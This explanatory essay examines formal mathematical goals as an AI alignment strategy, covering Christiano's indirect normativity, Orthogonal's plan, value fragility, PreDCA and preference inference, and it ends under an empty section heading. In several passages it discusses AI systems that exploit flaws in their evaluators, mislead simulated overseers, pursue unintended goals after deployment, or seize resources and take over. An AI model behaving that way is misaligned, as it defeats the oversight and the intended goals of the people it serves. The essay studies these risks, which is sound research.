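# Mathematical goals as a strategy for AI alignment, and the case that they are not enough

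## What it means to give an AI a mathematical goal

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. A small family of proposals in the field is based on the view that choosing the goal is the main obstacle. Their supporters hope to write a goal entirely in mathematics that would lead to good results however capable the machine pursuing it became. They call this a formal goal, meaning one that leaves the machine no words to interpret. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published an early attempt in 2012, and Tamsin Leake later founded a research organisation, Orthogonal, to pursue the same aim.

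Developers usually train a language model on a large amount of human writing and then guide it with principles in plain English. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* points out that one such set of principles, the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, depends on the model's grasp of notions like "helpful" and "harmless". A formal goal, by contrast, would have to work without such notions.

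### Choosing by expected utility

What a machine would do with a formal goal depends on how it chooses, and the usual model of choice comes from decision theory. An agent, in this theory, is anything that chooses actions for the sake of their outcomes. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher meaning more preferred. Since an agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products. The sum is the expected utility of the action *a*:

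E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes *o*

The agent then chooses the action for which this sum is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates the rule with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker's utility is 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 for getting wet.

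| Action | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |

So the walker should take the umbrella. This answer depends on the walker's beliefs as much as on the goal. If the walker had the same utilities but thought the chance of rain was below one half, leaving the umbrella would be the better choice.

The choice also depends on how far apart the utilities are, not only on their order. The encyclopedia replaces 0, 5 and 10 with 2, 4 and 8. Getting wet is still worst and being dry with free hands is still best, but leaving the umbrella at home now wins by 4.4 to 4. The reason lies in how theorists construct the numbers. *Foundations of Computational Agents*, an AI textbook, lists six axioms of rational preference and proves that any agent obeying them has a utility for every outcome. One axiom is transitivity: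 an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. The proof gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. Any outcome in between gets the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance *p* of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. For being dry with an umbrella, *p* is 1/2 on the original scale and 1/3 on the altered one. Leaving the umbrella at home is a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so the original walker takes the umbrella and the altered one leaves it. Whoever writes a formal goal therefore has to get the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes right, as well as their order. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the agent's choices.

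The phrase "given the action" also needs a definition. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if she expects a person to take only that box, and nothing if she expects the person to also take an open box containing $1,000. Suppose she is right nine times in ten, whichever choice the person makes. If the probabilities reflect what a choice is evidence for, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has one of $101,000. If they reflect what a choice causes, taking both is always better by $1,000, because the closed box is already full or empty. Decision theorists call these the evidential and causal readings, and they have not settled which is correct. Two agents with the same utility function could therefore choose differently, so a formal goal determines behaviour only together with a set of beliefs and a decision rule.

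Rationality in the textbook's sense puts no conditions on an agent's utility function, so an agent that valued paperclips above everything could satisfy all six axioms. People often violate them. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease that would kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% did when the same programme was described as leaving 400 people to die. A formula meant to capture what people want can't simply copy a utility function from their choices, because there may be no consistent one. Philosophers also dispute expected utility as an ideal. It remains the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists four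 major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

### Theorems, coffee and lifts

"Mathematical goal" can mean at least three things, and arguments about one often fail for another.

Giving an AI a mathematical goal can mean giving it a goal about mathematical objects, such as proving a theorem or winning at chess. Success is then a formal property, which a program can check without any information about the world. *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, a forum post sceptical of formal goals, grants that it is easy to state a goal like "find a proof of the Goldbach conjecture", which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Such a goal may still be harmful, and the post raises the possibility of a superintelligent prover turning all available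 matter into a computer.

The alignment proposals need a formula that scores actions or outcomes in the world. The forum post gives the example of a machine meant to bring its owner coffee, with utility 1 if the owner has coffee and 0 otherwise. This formula still depends on the English phrase "has coffee", which is not defined mathematically. Nobody knows how to define it by the positions and properties of atoms without leaving loopholes, just as nobody would try to define "cat" by rules about pixels. One could instead give the instruction in words to a machine that understands English, but the machine would then need a prior goal of turning English sentences into formulas and maximising them, which looks harder to formalise than coffee. Training the machine by feedback means giving up on a goal fixed in advance. A human who slavishly pursued coffee would not show that the goal can be made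 mathematical, because that person would rely on human intuitions about what having coffee is.

These objections rest on a limit of the theorem about utilities. It shows that any sufficiently coherent agent can be described by some utility function after the fact, but not that engineers can choose a utility function beforehand and build an agent that has it. According to *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), an agent with a built-in utility function needs a "utility oracle", a component that returns a consistent value for any state of the world, and this would be incredibly difficult or impossible to build for almost any goal that people would want to give a highly capable AI.

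Neither argument rules out a less direct formula. One reply to the coffee question suggested indirect normativity, which defines the goal by a process that would find the right values instead of listing them. The reply conceded that Christiano's version does not work. Orthogonal's candidate, a question-answer scheme called QACI, is also indirect and locates a person through a unique piece of data. Instead of coffee, such proposals have to define a person's deliberation, or whatever stands in for it, which is also a fact about the world.

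The remaining sense is a formal specification of permitted behaviour, meaning a statement that any run of a system either satisfies or violates. "The lift doors never open between floors" is an example. A specification need not rank the behaviours it permits, and a lift that never moves satisfies this one. In the discussion under the coffee post, a programmer observed that his code for inserting a record into a database was a kind of specification of that task. He argued that one can prove things about such code, but that it spells out exactly how to do the job, so the system has little power to do anything the programmer did not ask for. This limits what the database example shows. The post's author replied that a database is a formal system, like the game of Go, whereas the puzzle concerned the real world.

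"Formal goal", in Orthogonal's plan, refers to the formula that scores actions or outcomes in the world.

### Outer and inner alignment

A written goal may fail to match what people want, and a machine may fail to pursue the goal as written. Avoiding the first failure is called outer alignment, and avoiding the second is called inner alignment. Both terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In machine learning, developers specify an objective function, and a training process searches for model parameters that score well on it. The paper examines the case where this search produces a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that do well by some objective represented inside it. The paper's glossary calls such a model a mesa-optimizer, its internal objective the mesa-objective, and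 the training process's objective the base objective. In the original usage, outer alignment is agreement between the base objective and the programmers' intentions, and inner alignment is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective.

Suppose developers reward a robot for delivering parcels in a town where every customer happens to have a red door. The robot might learn to seek red doors instead. The reward would be fine, but the robot's goal wouldn't match it. A factory AI that faithfully maximises paperclips has the opposite problem. It pursues the goal it was given, but no amount of training data would make that goal worth having.

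The same two questions arise for a system that engineers build in some way other than training. In this wider sense, outer alignment means that the written goal matches what people want, and inner alignment means that the system pursues the written goal. The terms have taken on other meanings too. In his late 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models do not generalise in misaligned ways.

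Outer and inner alignment together do not guarantee safety. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, argued that they yield only intent alignment, which means, roughly, that if the system pursued its objective without ever making a mistake, it would do nothing that people would judge dangerous or catastrophic. Safe behaviour also requires capability robustness, meaning that the system pursues its objective well in conditions unlike those of its training. A reviewer of the post found this hard to pin down, and gave the example of an AI researcher with good aims who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. It is not obvious in what sense such a person lacks capability robustness. The same difficulty applies to formal goals, because the requirement to pursue the objective well has to cover every mistake a real, limited machine might make, and the definition gives no measure of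 how well is well enough.

### Why begin with the goal

*AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* distinguishes "aimability", making an AI do what its makers intend, from "goalcraft", finding goals that would lead to the best outcomes. It estimates that almost all technical work on alignment is on aimability. Orthogonal starts with goalcraft. Its plan, described in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (Leake, writing as carado, 2023), is first to build a formal goal that would lead to good worlds when pursued, then to design an AI that takes a formal goal as input and returns actions that pursue it in the worlds that people probably inhabit. These steps correspond to outer and inner alignment, respectively.

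The case for this order begins with what Leake calls backchaining, which means starting from an at least remotely plausible story in which the arrival of powerful AI ends well, and working backwards to what the story requires. On Leake's account, current systems are not strong agents pursuing a coherent goal. Such an agent might well emerge from current methods, but then nobody would have chosen its goal. This is the reason for wanting a new design that can be given a chosen goal, and a goal worth giving it.

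The demand for mathematical goals comes from a worry about ontology, the set of things and categories an agent uses to describe the world. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric, and an engineer of the time might have told a machine to keep as much caloric as possible in a room. Once the machine learned that caloric doesn't exist, its goal would refer to nothing, and its next actions would depend on how it replaced the missing concept. Leake expects human concepts to fail in this way as an AI learns and redesigns itself, so he rejects goals that point to a concept inside the AI's own model of the world. A goal made only of mathematics is supposed to keep its meaning when the AI's ontology changes.

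Leake also proposes testing a goal by imagining that its formula is given to a mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power, and asking whether the actions the oracle would take are desirable. Much of the test's appeal is that the answer does not depend on how anyone builds the eventual machine. Leake calls a goal that passes "eventually aligned", meaning that it gives good results once the AI pursuing it is capable enough, but not necessarily before. Engineers would then have to design an AI with limited computing power that is good enough to take satisfactory actions.

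This demanding standard makes most sense on the view set out in *my current outlook on ai risk mitigation*, which treats a single AI that repeatedly improves itself as the most likely scenario and holds that building a fully aligned one on the first try is easier than getting rival developers to coordinate. Transformer reports, more hopefully, that progress has been more incremental than some feared, so researchers have been able to correct their methods from one model to the next. If that continues, a goal that is right in the limit matters less. Leake expects the plan to succeed in fewer than half of possible futures, perhaps in fewer than a tenth, but claims that the alternatives do worse.

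Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks splitting the problem in two is a mistake. His essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* responds to the strategy as Christiano once described it in an interview, in which researchers first develop an objective that captures what humans want, then build a system that has internalised it. Turner argues that if an agent is built to maximise evaluations of how many diamonds a plan will produce, it will seek high evaluations rather than diamonds, and will exploit any plan that fools the evaluator. He is 95% confident that objectives of this kind can be fooled in this way. He adds that researchers know of no objective that is safe to maximise for any real-world task, even making diamonds or duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else.

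Some of Turner's criticism does not apply to Orthogonal's plan. He mainly criticises how developers use scoring rules in training, and thinks they should treat the rule as a chisel that shapes a network and stop requiring it to match the goal they want the network to have. Orthogonal wants a machine that receives its goal as an input. But Turner's point about errors in the evaluator still fully applies, because a machine that maximises a formula will take whatever action scores highest, even one the formula's writers never imagined. The failures with diamonds and strawberries are also evidence against the plan, though less clearly. Orthogonal's researchers answer that a diamond is harder to define than a piece of data because it is a physical object.

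### The premises of the plan

As an argument, the plan runs from four premises, the four conditions, to the conclusion that people could switch such a machine on and expect good results:

1. The formula is right: an agent of unlimited ability that maximised it would bring about what people want.
2. A system that people can actually build pursues this formula, and not something that merely resembled it during development.
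3. The system's early approximations are safe: while it cannot yet work out what the formula recommends, acting on its best guesses does no irreparable harm.
4. The formula stays right in a changing world, as people, other agents and the machine itself change.

The oracle test mainly checks whether the formula is right. It is much less useful for checking whether anyone can build a machine that pursues the formula, or how well that machine would approximate it, because the test assumes an oracle that already exists and never approximates. In the umbrella example, if the utilities and the true 0.6 chance of rain stay the same but the walker's crude forecast puts the chance at 0.3, leaving the umbrella appears to be worth 7 against 5. The walker therefore leaves it, though that option is really worth 4. The walker faithfully pursued the right utility function but chose wrongly because the forecast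 was a poor approximation. A wet coat does little harm, but a machine with great influence over the world could make the same kind of mistake and cause large-scale harm that nobody can undo.

Many proponents accept that nobody has met the condition that the AI actually pursue the goal. Leake's essay lists the design of the AI as a separate task, and adds that its builders would have to ensure that the system is already past the point at which the goal becomes safe to pursue. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski, who works on formal approaches, describes the difficulty as a problem that still needs definitions. A system may appear to perform well during training and then competently pursue unintended goals once deployed. The disagreement is partly about which problem to work on first. Proponents who start with the goal argue that being able to give a powerful AI a goal is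 of little use without knowing which goal to give it, and that the choice of goal affects what sort of AI to design. Critics answer that a formula is of little use if nobody can install it, and if the sceptics about utility oracles are right, a formula of the needed kind may be impossible to build in.

To illustrate how much solving the goal would help, suppose that each of the four conditions had an even chance of holding, independently of the others. The whole plan would then have a one in sixteen chance of succeeding. Knowing for certain that the formula was right would double that to one in eight, but the plan would still fail seven times in eight. Making any other single condition certain would help just as much.

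## Defining the goal by a person's reflection or inferred preferences

Supporters of formal goals generally avoid the most obvious way to write a formula that scores outcomes, which is to list the things people value, weight each one, and define them all in mathematics. They doubt that anyone could get the whole list and all the weights right, and they expect a slightly wrong list to do great harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called human value "fragile" in this sense in 2009. If someone alters a correct description of what people value and then optimizes the world for the altered version, people may find the result worthless.

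### How small a mistake can be

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, looked for the exact conditions under which this can happen. In their model, a function *f* gives the value that people place on each state of the world, and researchers train an agent with its own value function *g*. The researchers can't make *g* equal to *f*. They can only test whether the two are close, and they deploy the agent if it passes. The agent then optimizes the world for *g* with power *k*. At *k* = 0 every state keeps its original probability, and as *k* grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states where *g* is near its highest. Cross and colleagues call *g* catastrophic if increasing *k* without limit drives the expected value of *f* to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and method of optimization.

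They begin with a world that has a finite number of states, each worth between 0 and 1. The test limits the share of states on which *f* and *g* differ. If people regard no state as perfect, so that *f* is always below 1, a catastrophic *g* can pass as soon as the test tolerates a single wrong state. The example is an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction:

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
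|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

One simple model of optimization multiplies the starting probability *p* of each state by a factor that grows with *g*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(x) = p(x) × e^(k × g(x)) ÷ Σ p(y) × e^(k × g(y)), summed over all states *y*

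If the four settings are equally likely at first, the expected value to people is 0.5. It is still 0.49 at *k* = 1, but it falls to 0.26 at *k* = 10. At *k* = 50 it is below 0.01, because the crash is almost certain. Someone who watched this agent only while it was weak would see almost nothing wrong.

Failing people this badly is harder if they regard some states as perfect. If *f* takes at least three different values, a catastrophic *g* must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other state.

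The result is worse for a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Here the researchers ensure that *f* and *g* rarely differ by more than some tolerance. However small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions, some catastrophic *g* still passes. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a very thin spike to *f* at the state people like least, so that *g* reaches its maximum there. The test almost never samples the spike, but a powerful optimizer steers toward it.

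The case closest to a written list of values is a world that people judge by several attributes. The researchers have found every attribute that matters, and *g* rises with each of them, as *f* does, but trades them off at different rates. Cross and colleagues consider the frontier of possible outcomes, where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. Some *g* of this kind will hold human value to η or less in the limit of optimization if and only if people would value some point on this frontier at only η. For example, a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could end up serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all. Such a *g* can bring about the very worst outcome only if the set of possible outcomes has an unusual shape, but partial catastrophes don't require this.

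These results show which value functions can pass a test, but not how likely training is to produce them. Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce. Cross and colleagues concede that the spike is an unnatural function, and they expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. This defence is weaker for the restaurant than for the spike, because a wrong weight is the sort of mistake that someone writing a list would make. The danger also comes from maximizing. Cross and colleagues recommend work on designs that limit maximizing, such as the quantilizer, which picks an action from some top fraction of its options instead of always taking the best one.

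### Christiano's construction

Indirect normativity is meant to spare people from having to list their values. A well-known version, stated in plain English, is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which would give an AI the values people would have if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a forum post by an admirer of the idea, divides the work into finding out how humans make choices, idealizing that procedure by its own standards, and building the result into an AI. The first two parts are unsolved problems in neuroscience and decision theory, respectively.

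In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered a definition stated entirely in mathematics. He published it in April on his blog, Ordinary Ideas, and clarified much of what he meant in exchanges with readers under a companion post, *Formalizing value extrapolation* (2012).

The construction starts with a mathematical model of one human mind, called H. It defines H as whatever model an exhaustive search would find to explain recorded data about a person, such as brain scans, so nobody has to build the model. Christiano had already pointed out a problem with definitions of this kind in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011). If the universe has a short description, that description may be the simplest explanation of the person's behaviour, and the search would then fail to isolate anything about the person.

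H then gets a hypothetical place to think, called T, which is an idealized computer without limits on time or memory. Christiano said that T could be specified by the textbook definition of a Turing machine or by a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. He expected the person to begin by creating pleasant surroundings and some company, either copies of themselves or emulations of other people, before working out what should happen in the real world. The person might accidentally start a program that never ends. A rule that stopped any program after, say, a million years would prevent that, but Christiano ultimately wanted the person to be able to run programs of any length. A reader suggested keeping the limit and adding an instruction that immediately determines whether a given program would ever stop.

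When the reflection ends, H outputs a single number, the utility, which the AI's goal is to make as high as possible. The AI does not have to run the reflection. A blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define and very hard to compute. An AI could still hold beliefs about the number and choose the action with the highest expected utility, as the walker did without knowing whether it would rain.

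Although the program is fixed, its output can depend on how the AI behaves, because the simulated people can use their unlimited computer to simulate the AI too. They report a high number if they find that it behaves well and a low one if not. The AI is then much like the person choosing boxes in Newcomb's problem. Its choice doesn't cause the number, but the number depends on an accurate prediction of its choice. So the AI needs a decision rule that gives weight to this kind of dependence. Christiano had in mind updateless decision theory, in which, roughly, an agent chooses as though it were settling the output of its own decision procedure wherever that procedure appears. One reader described the arrangement as a trade between the AI, which can act in our world but cares only about the number, and the simulated people, who control the number but care about our world. Christiano hoped that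 the simulated people could use the number to guide the AI in detail, even encouraging it to replace itself with a different sort of agent.

Christiano did not think the construction adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He told readers that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that defining them precisely at least lets people object to them in precise terms.

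### Keeping the AI out of the reflection

If the simulated people choose the number by predicting what the AI will do, the AI may be able to influence their choice. For example, they might run a copy of the AI to see how it behaves, and an AI that expected this could adopt a policy of using any such copy to mislead them. One reader worried that the AI would get the hypothetical human to output a definition that was easy to maximize, and called this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

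Another participant replied that the inner process should take no input from the AI and should output its result blindly. He called this a reverse AI box because it would keep the AI out instead of confining it. The people inside would have to avoid running the AI on their computer, but he saw no additional problem there, since they would have to avoid running any dangerous AI anyway. The reader who had raised the worry accepted that point.

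However, the reply fits badly with the single number. People who receive no input can find out what the AI does only by simulating it or reasoning about it, and they can't reward it for behaving well unless they find out. The participant who proposed the box answered that the AI is supposed to control the value that the finished definition yields, but must never control the researchers who write the definition. The first reader suspected that Christiano saw even this as a rule of thumb that the simulated people might drop once they understood enough theory to study the AI safely.

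A ban on input is easy to write into the formula, but it does not stop someone inside with an unlimited computer from recreating the AI. The construction relies on the simulated people's good judgement to prevent that. They could avoid the problem by returning a complete rule for scoring actions, which wouldn't require them to watch the AI. But they would have to write the rule without seeing the world it applied to. The participant who proposed the box doubted that a self-contained description of the world could ever be enough, and thought that any solution had to include making observations.

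### Reasoning about a definition nobody can compute

Christiano's plan also requires an AI to draw useful conclusions from the definition long before it could compute anything close to the answer. He argued that if an AI could do any reasoning that people can, it would know to avoid whatever people suspect the reflection would condemn, such as torture.

A reader tested this argument by replacing the brain data in the formula with its cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the data but nobody can feasibly turn back into the data. The new formula also includes an instruction to search all possible data until some matches the hash. Mathematically, the goal is unchanged. People know where the hash came from, so they can still say that the goal probably condemns torture. The AI can't learn the hash's origin from the formula alone, so it is unsafe to assume that an AI can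 reason about its goal as well as the people who wrote it.

Christiano replied that an AI that recognized people as good predictors of other people could use their understanding, or just ask them. The reader did not see what it could ask, or how anyone could answer, when nobody knows how to express "torture" in the AI's formal terms. The hash is an extreme case, and brain scans do contain the information the AI needs. But the reader doubted that an AI with roughly the computing power needed to emulate a brain could extract a usable model of a person from scans, and until it could, the formula would give it little guidance. Participants coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for such a system, and feared that it might seize resources early on, or even use up the universe trying to compute its goal. One of them thought an AI clever enough to work out that it should take over the world would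 also work out that it should not destroy the world in the process.

Christiano later came to share the main doubt about the 2012 definition, that an AI able to acquire power might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition of utility. He was less concerned that the hypothetical humans would live very differently from real ones and so might reach different or worse conclusions. In a later version, he defined utility by what people living in the real world under the AI's protection would say they wanted for their own future, which a capable AI should find easier to reason about. These people could leave the decision to their later selves as they grew wiser.

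The reader who had raised the hash objection was not convinced, because an AI needs to predict likely futures to gain power, but a chain of delegation could end with a person in a very unlikely future, whom the AI might predict badly. Christiano hoped to keep the people in the chain very similar to those who would really exist. He also conceded a new weakness. If people in one possible future discover that something went badly wrong in their past and report it, the AI will steer towards a different future and they will never exist, so they may prefer to say that all is well.

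### Trusting the person inside

Even a perfect reasoner would not help if the reflection itself went wrong. A reader of *Formalizing value extrapolation* imagined kidnapping someone and shutting them in a box for the rest of their life to answer a moral question. The prisoner might become resentful or mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite, and an exact simulation of the prisoner would do the same. Christiano replied that the unlimited computer would provide pleasant surroundings and company.

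Giving the person unlimited power creates other problems. Their first decisions about their surroundings might shape all the later ones, so the result could depend on accidents. Someone who could have any pleasure on demand might put the question off forever. One commenter thought it far too hard for a single person to build a society of emulated colleagues while keeping everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. Christiano himself noted that people who discovered they were hypothetical might change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter. If human values turn out to be largely selfish, the simulated people might direct the AI to serve them instead of the living.

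The people who set up the reflection also make moral choices without meaning to. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but having been hungry may also be part of why people sympathize with others, which is a reason to include it. The model's builders have to choose, and after centuries of simulated thought their choice might matter a great deal. The post argues that the construction replaces the question of what is right with the question of how long to run the simulation, about which people have much weaker intuitions.

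The modeller's choices would hardly matter if the best values stood out so clearly that almost anyone who reflected for long enough would find them, whatever the details of the set-up. The post considers this possibility but does not treat it as certain enough to stake the future on, and nobody has tested it. It adds that reflection ending in a nearly correct utility function would give no security, because strongly optimizing for that function could lead to a very different world from optimizing for the correct one. The fragility results support this, since they apply to any slightly wrong function, whether it comes from a list, a training run or a simulated philosopher.

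*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* makes the more practical complaint that Christiano formalized only the act of handing the problem to someone else. The plan assumes one function that turns a researcher into a causal model and another that asks the model to solve the problem, and it leaves all the difficult details to those functions. The post adds that other kinds of AI will probably exist before anyone can emulate a brain. It argues that researchers should therefore work directly on neuroscience and decision theory, much as they would if they were working out a roundworm's utility function to make an AI friendly to it.

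A defender replied that the AI needs only educated guesses about what the simulated people would conclude. He said it would be strange if a powerful AI couldn't make them, since people can guess what they will think tomorrow. He added that he would gladly switch to the direct problem, but he knew of no promising way to begin on it.

### Inferring values from a working mind

Two later proposals do attempt the direct problem. They treat people as agents who already have utility functions, and they define the goal by a procedure for extracting those functions.

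PreDCA, by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, stands for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". It rests on a theory that Kosoy and Appel developed in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* for agents that reason about a physical world they are part of. Roughly speaking, the theory's central tool, the bridge transform, takes a hypothesis about the universe and determines which computations the universe is running, and these should include human minds.

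PreDCA then looks for the AI's precursors. A program counts as a precursor if it could have prevented the AI from ever running. The AI's developers are precursors because they could have decided not to switch it on. Other things may qualify too, so the classification step picks out a smaller group likely to contain the user. Finally, the AI acts to maximize the user's utility function.

To find that function, Kosoy measures how intelligent an agent is relative to a given utility function U. The measure depends on the probability that a random policy would score at least as high on U as the agent's policy does. If only one random policy in a million would score as high, the agent is very good at pursuing U, which is evidence that U is what it wants.

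An AI whose goal depended on what people say or do could change the goal by changing the people. PreDCA is meant to prevent this by basing the goal on programs that were already running before anyone switched the AI on, so rewiring or killing the user afterwards would not alter it. The AI might still be wrong about the past, for instance if someone had planted false evidence or manipulated its prior over possible worlds. The scheme is also far from a working system. "Running" and "agentic" are both hard to define, and according to advice for researchers interested in the project, reaching real-world demonstrations would take many people many years.

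June Ku's metaethical AI relies more on moral philosophy. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku starts from mathematical models of the world and of every adult human brain in it. Each brain has a rational utility function, the one its own decision procedure would arrive at if it made better decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of its values. These decisions are about what to value and how to decide, so Ku judges each person's values by that person's own higher standards. A social welfare function then combines everyone's utilities into one to produce the AI's goal. According to a reply under *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, the aim is to get the definition philosophically right, and a practical AI could approximate it from whatever data about humans it had. Ku does not expect any real machine to scan every brain.

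One participant in the discussion of that talk preferred Christiano's 2012 design because it takes fewer positions on what morality is. He also doubted that people's fundamental standards determine their moral views. Those views seem to depend a lot on people's surroundings and the competition for status there, and some people may want to protect their present views from further reflection. If so, Ku's procedure might give a definite answer only because of how Ku chose to define "unrelated distortions".

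### One choice and two opposite sets of values

Anyone who infers values from behaviour has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no one can do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in every situation, and has to find a planner and reward function for which *p*(R) = π.

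Take a smoker who accepts a cigarette. At least three pairs fit this choice:

| Value of smoking | Value of abstaining | How the smoker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| −1 | 1 | Takes the option with the lower value |
| 0 | 0 | Smokes, whatever the values are |

An AI that accepted the first line would supply cigarettes, one that accepted the second would hide them, and one that accepted the third would have no reason to do either.

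More observations would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows a person's whole policy and can predict every action perfectly. For any pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour, they construct another in which the reward function is reversed and the planner reverses it back before acting, so the behaviour is exactly the same. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. So if an AI makes no assumptions about how rational people are, then whatever it does, people might have a reward function by which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

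Choosing the simplest pair, as scientists often do with theories that fit the data equally well, would favour empty explanations over realistic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any pair that fits can be run to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The third line of the table is just the policy with a short instruction to ignore all values, so it is close to that minimum. A realistic account of the smoker, with a craving, a wish to quit and a habit of giving in, contains more information than the behaviour does, so it should take a longer program. Reversing the signs in such an account adds almost nothing to its length, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes the account from its opposite.

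This part of the argument is not a full proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true account of human values is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that the result holds for reasonable languages, and "reasonable" has no settled definition.

They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which no observation can supply. They point out that people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions. A common one in machine learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its value. This breaks the tie. If the smoker accepts nine cigarettes out of ten, the assumption implies that smoking is worth about 2.2 more than abstaining, since *e* to the power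 2.2 is roughly 9. But it gives the same answer for a smoker who desperately wants to quit, because it treats mistakes as random, while an addict's mistakes consistently favor smoking.

Kosoy's measure of intelligence also assumes that agents are good at getting what they want. Suppose the smoker accepts ten cigarettes in a row. Only one random policy in 1,024 would do as well by a utility function that counts cigarettes, whereas every policy would do at least as well by one that counts refusals. So the measure rules out the reversed values, but on this evidence it also implies that the smoker wants to smoke. PreDCA uses more evidence than the ten choices, because it examines the program behind them, including what the smoker would do in other circumstances, such as buying nicotine patches on a calm morning. Ku's method looks at the mind in more detail and gives special status to a person's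 decisions about what to value. It could therefore find that a smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes values quitting. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns behaviour, so it does not show that such methods fail. But Ku had to choose to trust the wish over the craving, because a brain scan could not settle which to trust.

Christiano questioned whether there is any fixed utility function to recover. A person may consist of several processes with different goals, or may have preferences that change with time or with the options on offer. He asked what a method for inferring preferences would infer from a committee whose members had not yet reached a good compromise. A defender of inference replied that a committee that cooperated efficiently would behave as if it maximized a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Christiano answered that this assumed away the problem, since real committees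 and people do not yet cooperate that efficiently.

His own construction doesn't need to separate values from mistakes. It depends only on what a person would say at the end of a long reflection, so a good enough prediction of their behaviour will do. Its normative assumption is that the chosen conditions of reflection are good. Critics of indirect normativity have used this assumption to argue against it. They say people can already describe ways the reflection might go wrong, such as social pressure among the simulated people, so its output can't simply be what "human values" means.

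Supporters of inference do not claim that their definition will be perfectly precise. One of them expected that all the uncontrived ways of completing it would give utility functions similar enough for a good future whichever one the AI maximized. The railway agent's values were also similar to people's, and matched them exactly on three settings out of four, but the agent was dangerous because its one error was about the setting it liked best.

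## Locating a person in the world by a unique piece of data

A goal defined through someone's judgement has to specify mathematically whose judgement that is. Christiano's 2012 definition does this by searching for the best explanation of recorded brain data, and PreDCA looks for programs that could have kept the AI from running. *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* locates the person through a file on her computer. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson developed the mathematics at Orthogonal. QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval", and a counterfactual is what would have happened if some fact had been different. QACI is probably the most fully written-out formal goal so far, though several of its parts are still placeholders.

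### The question and the answer

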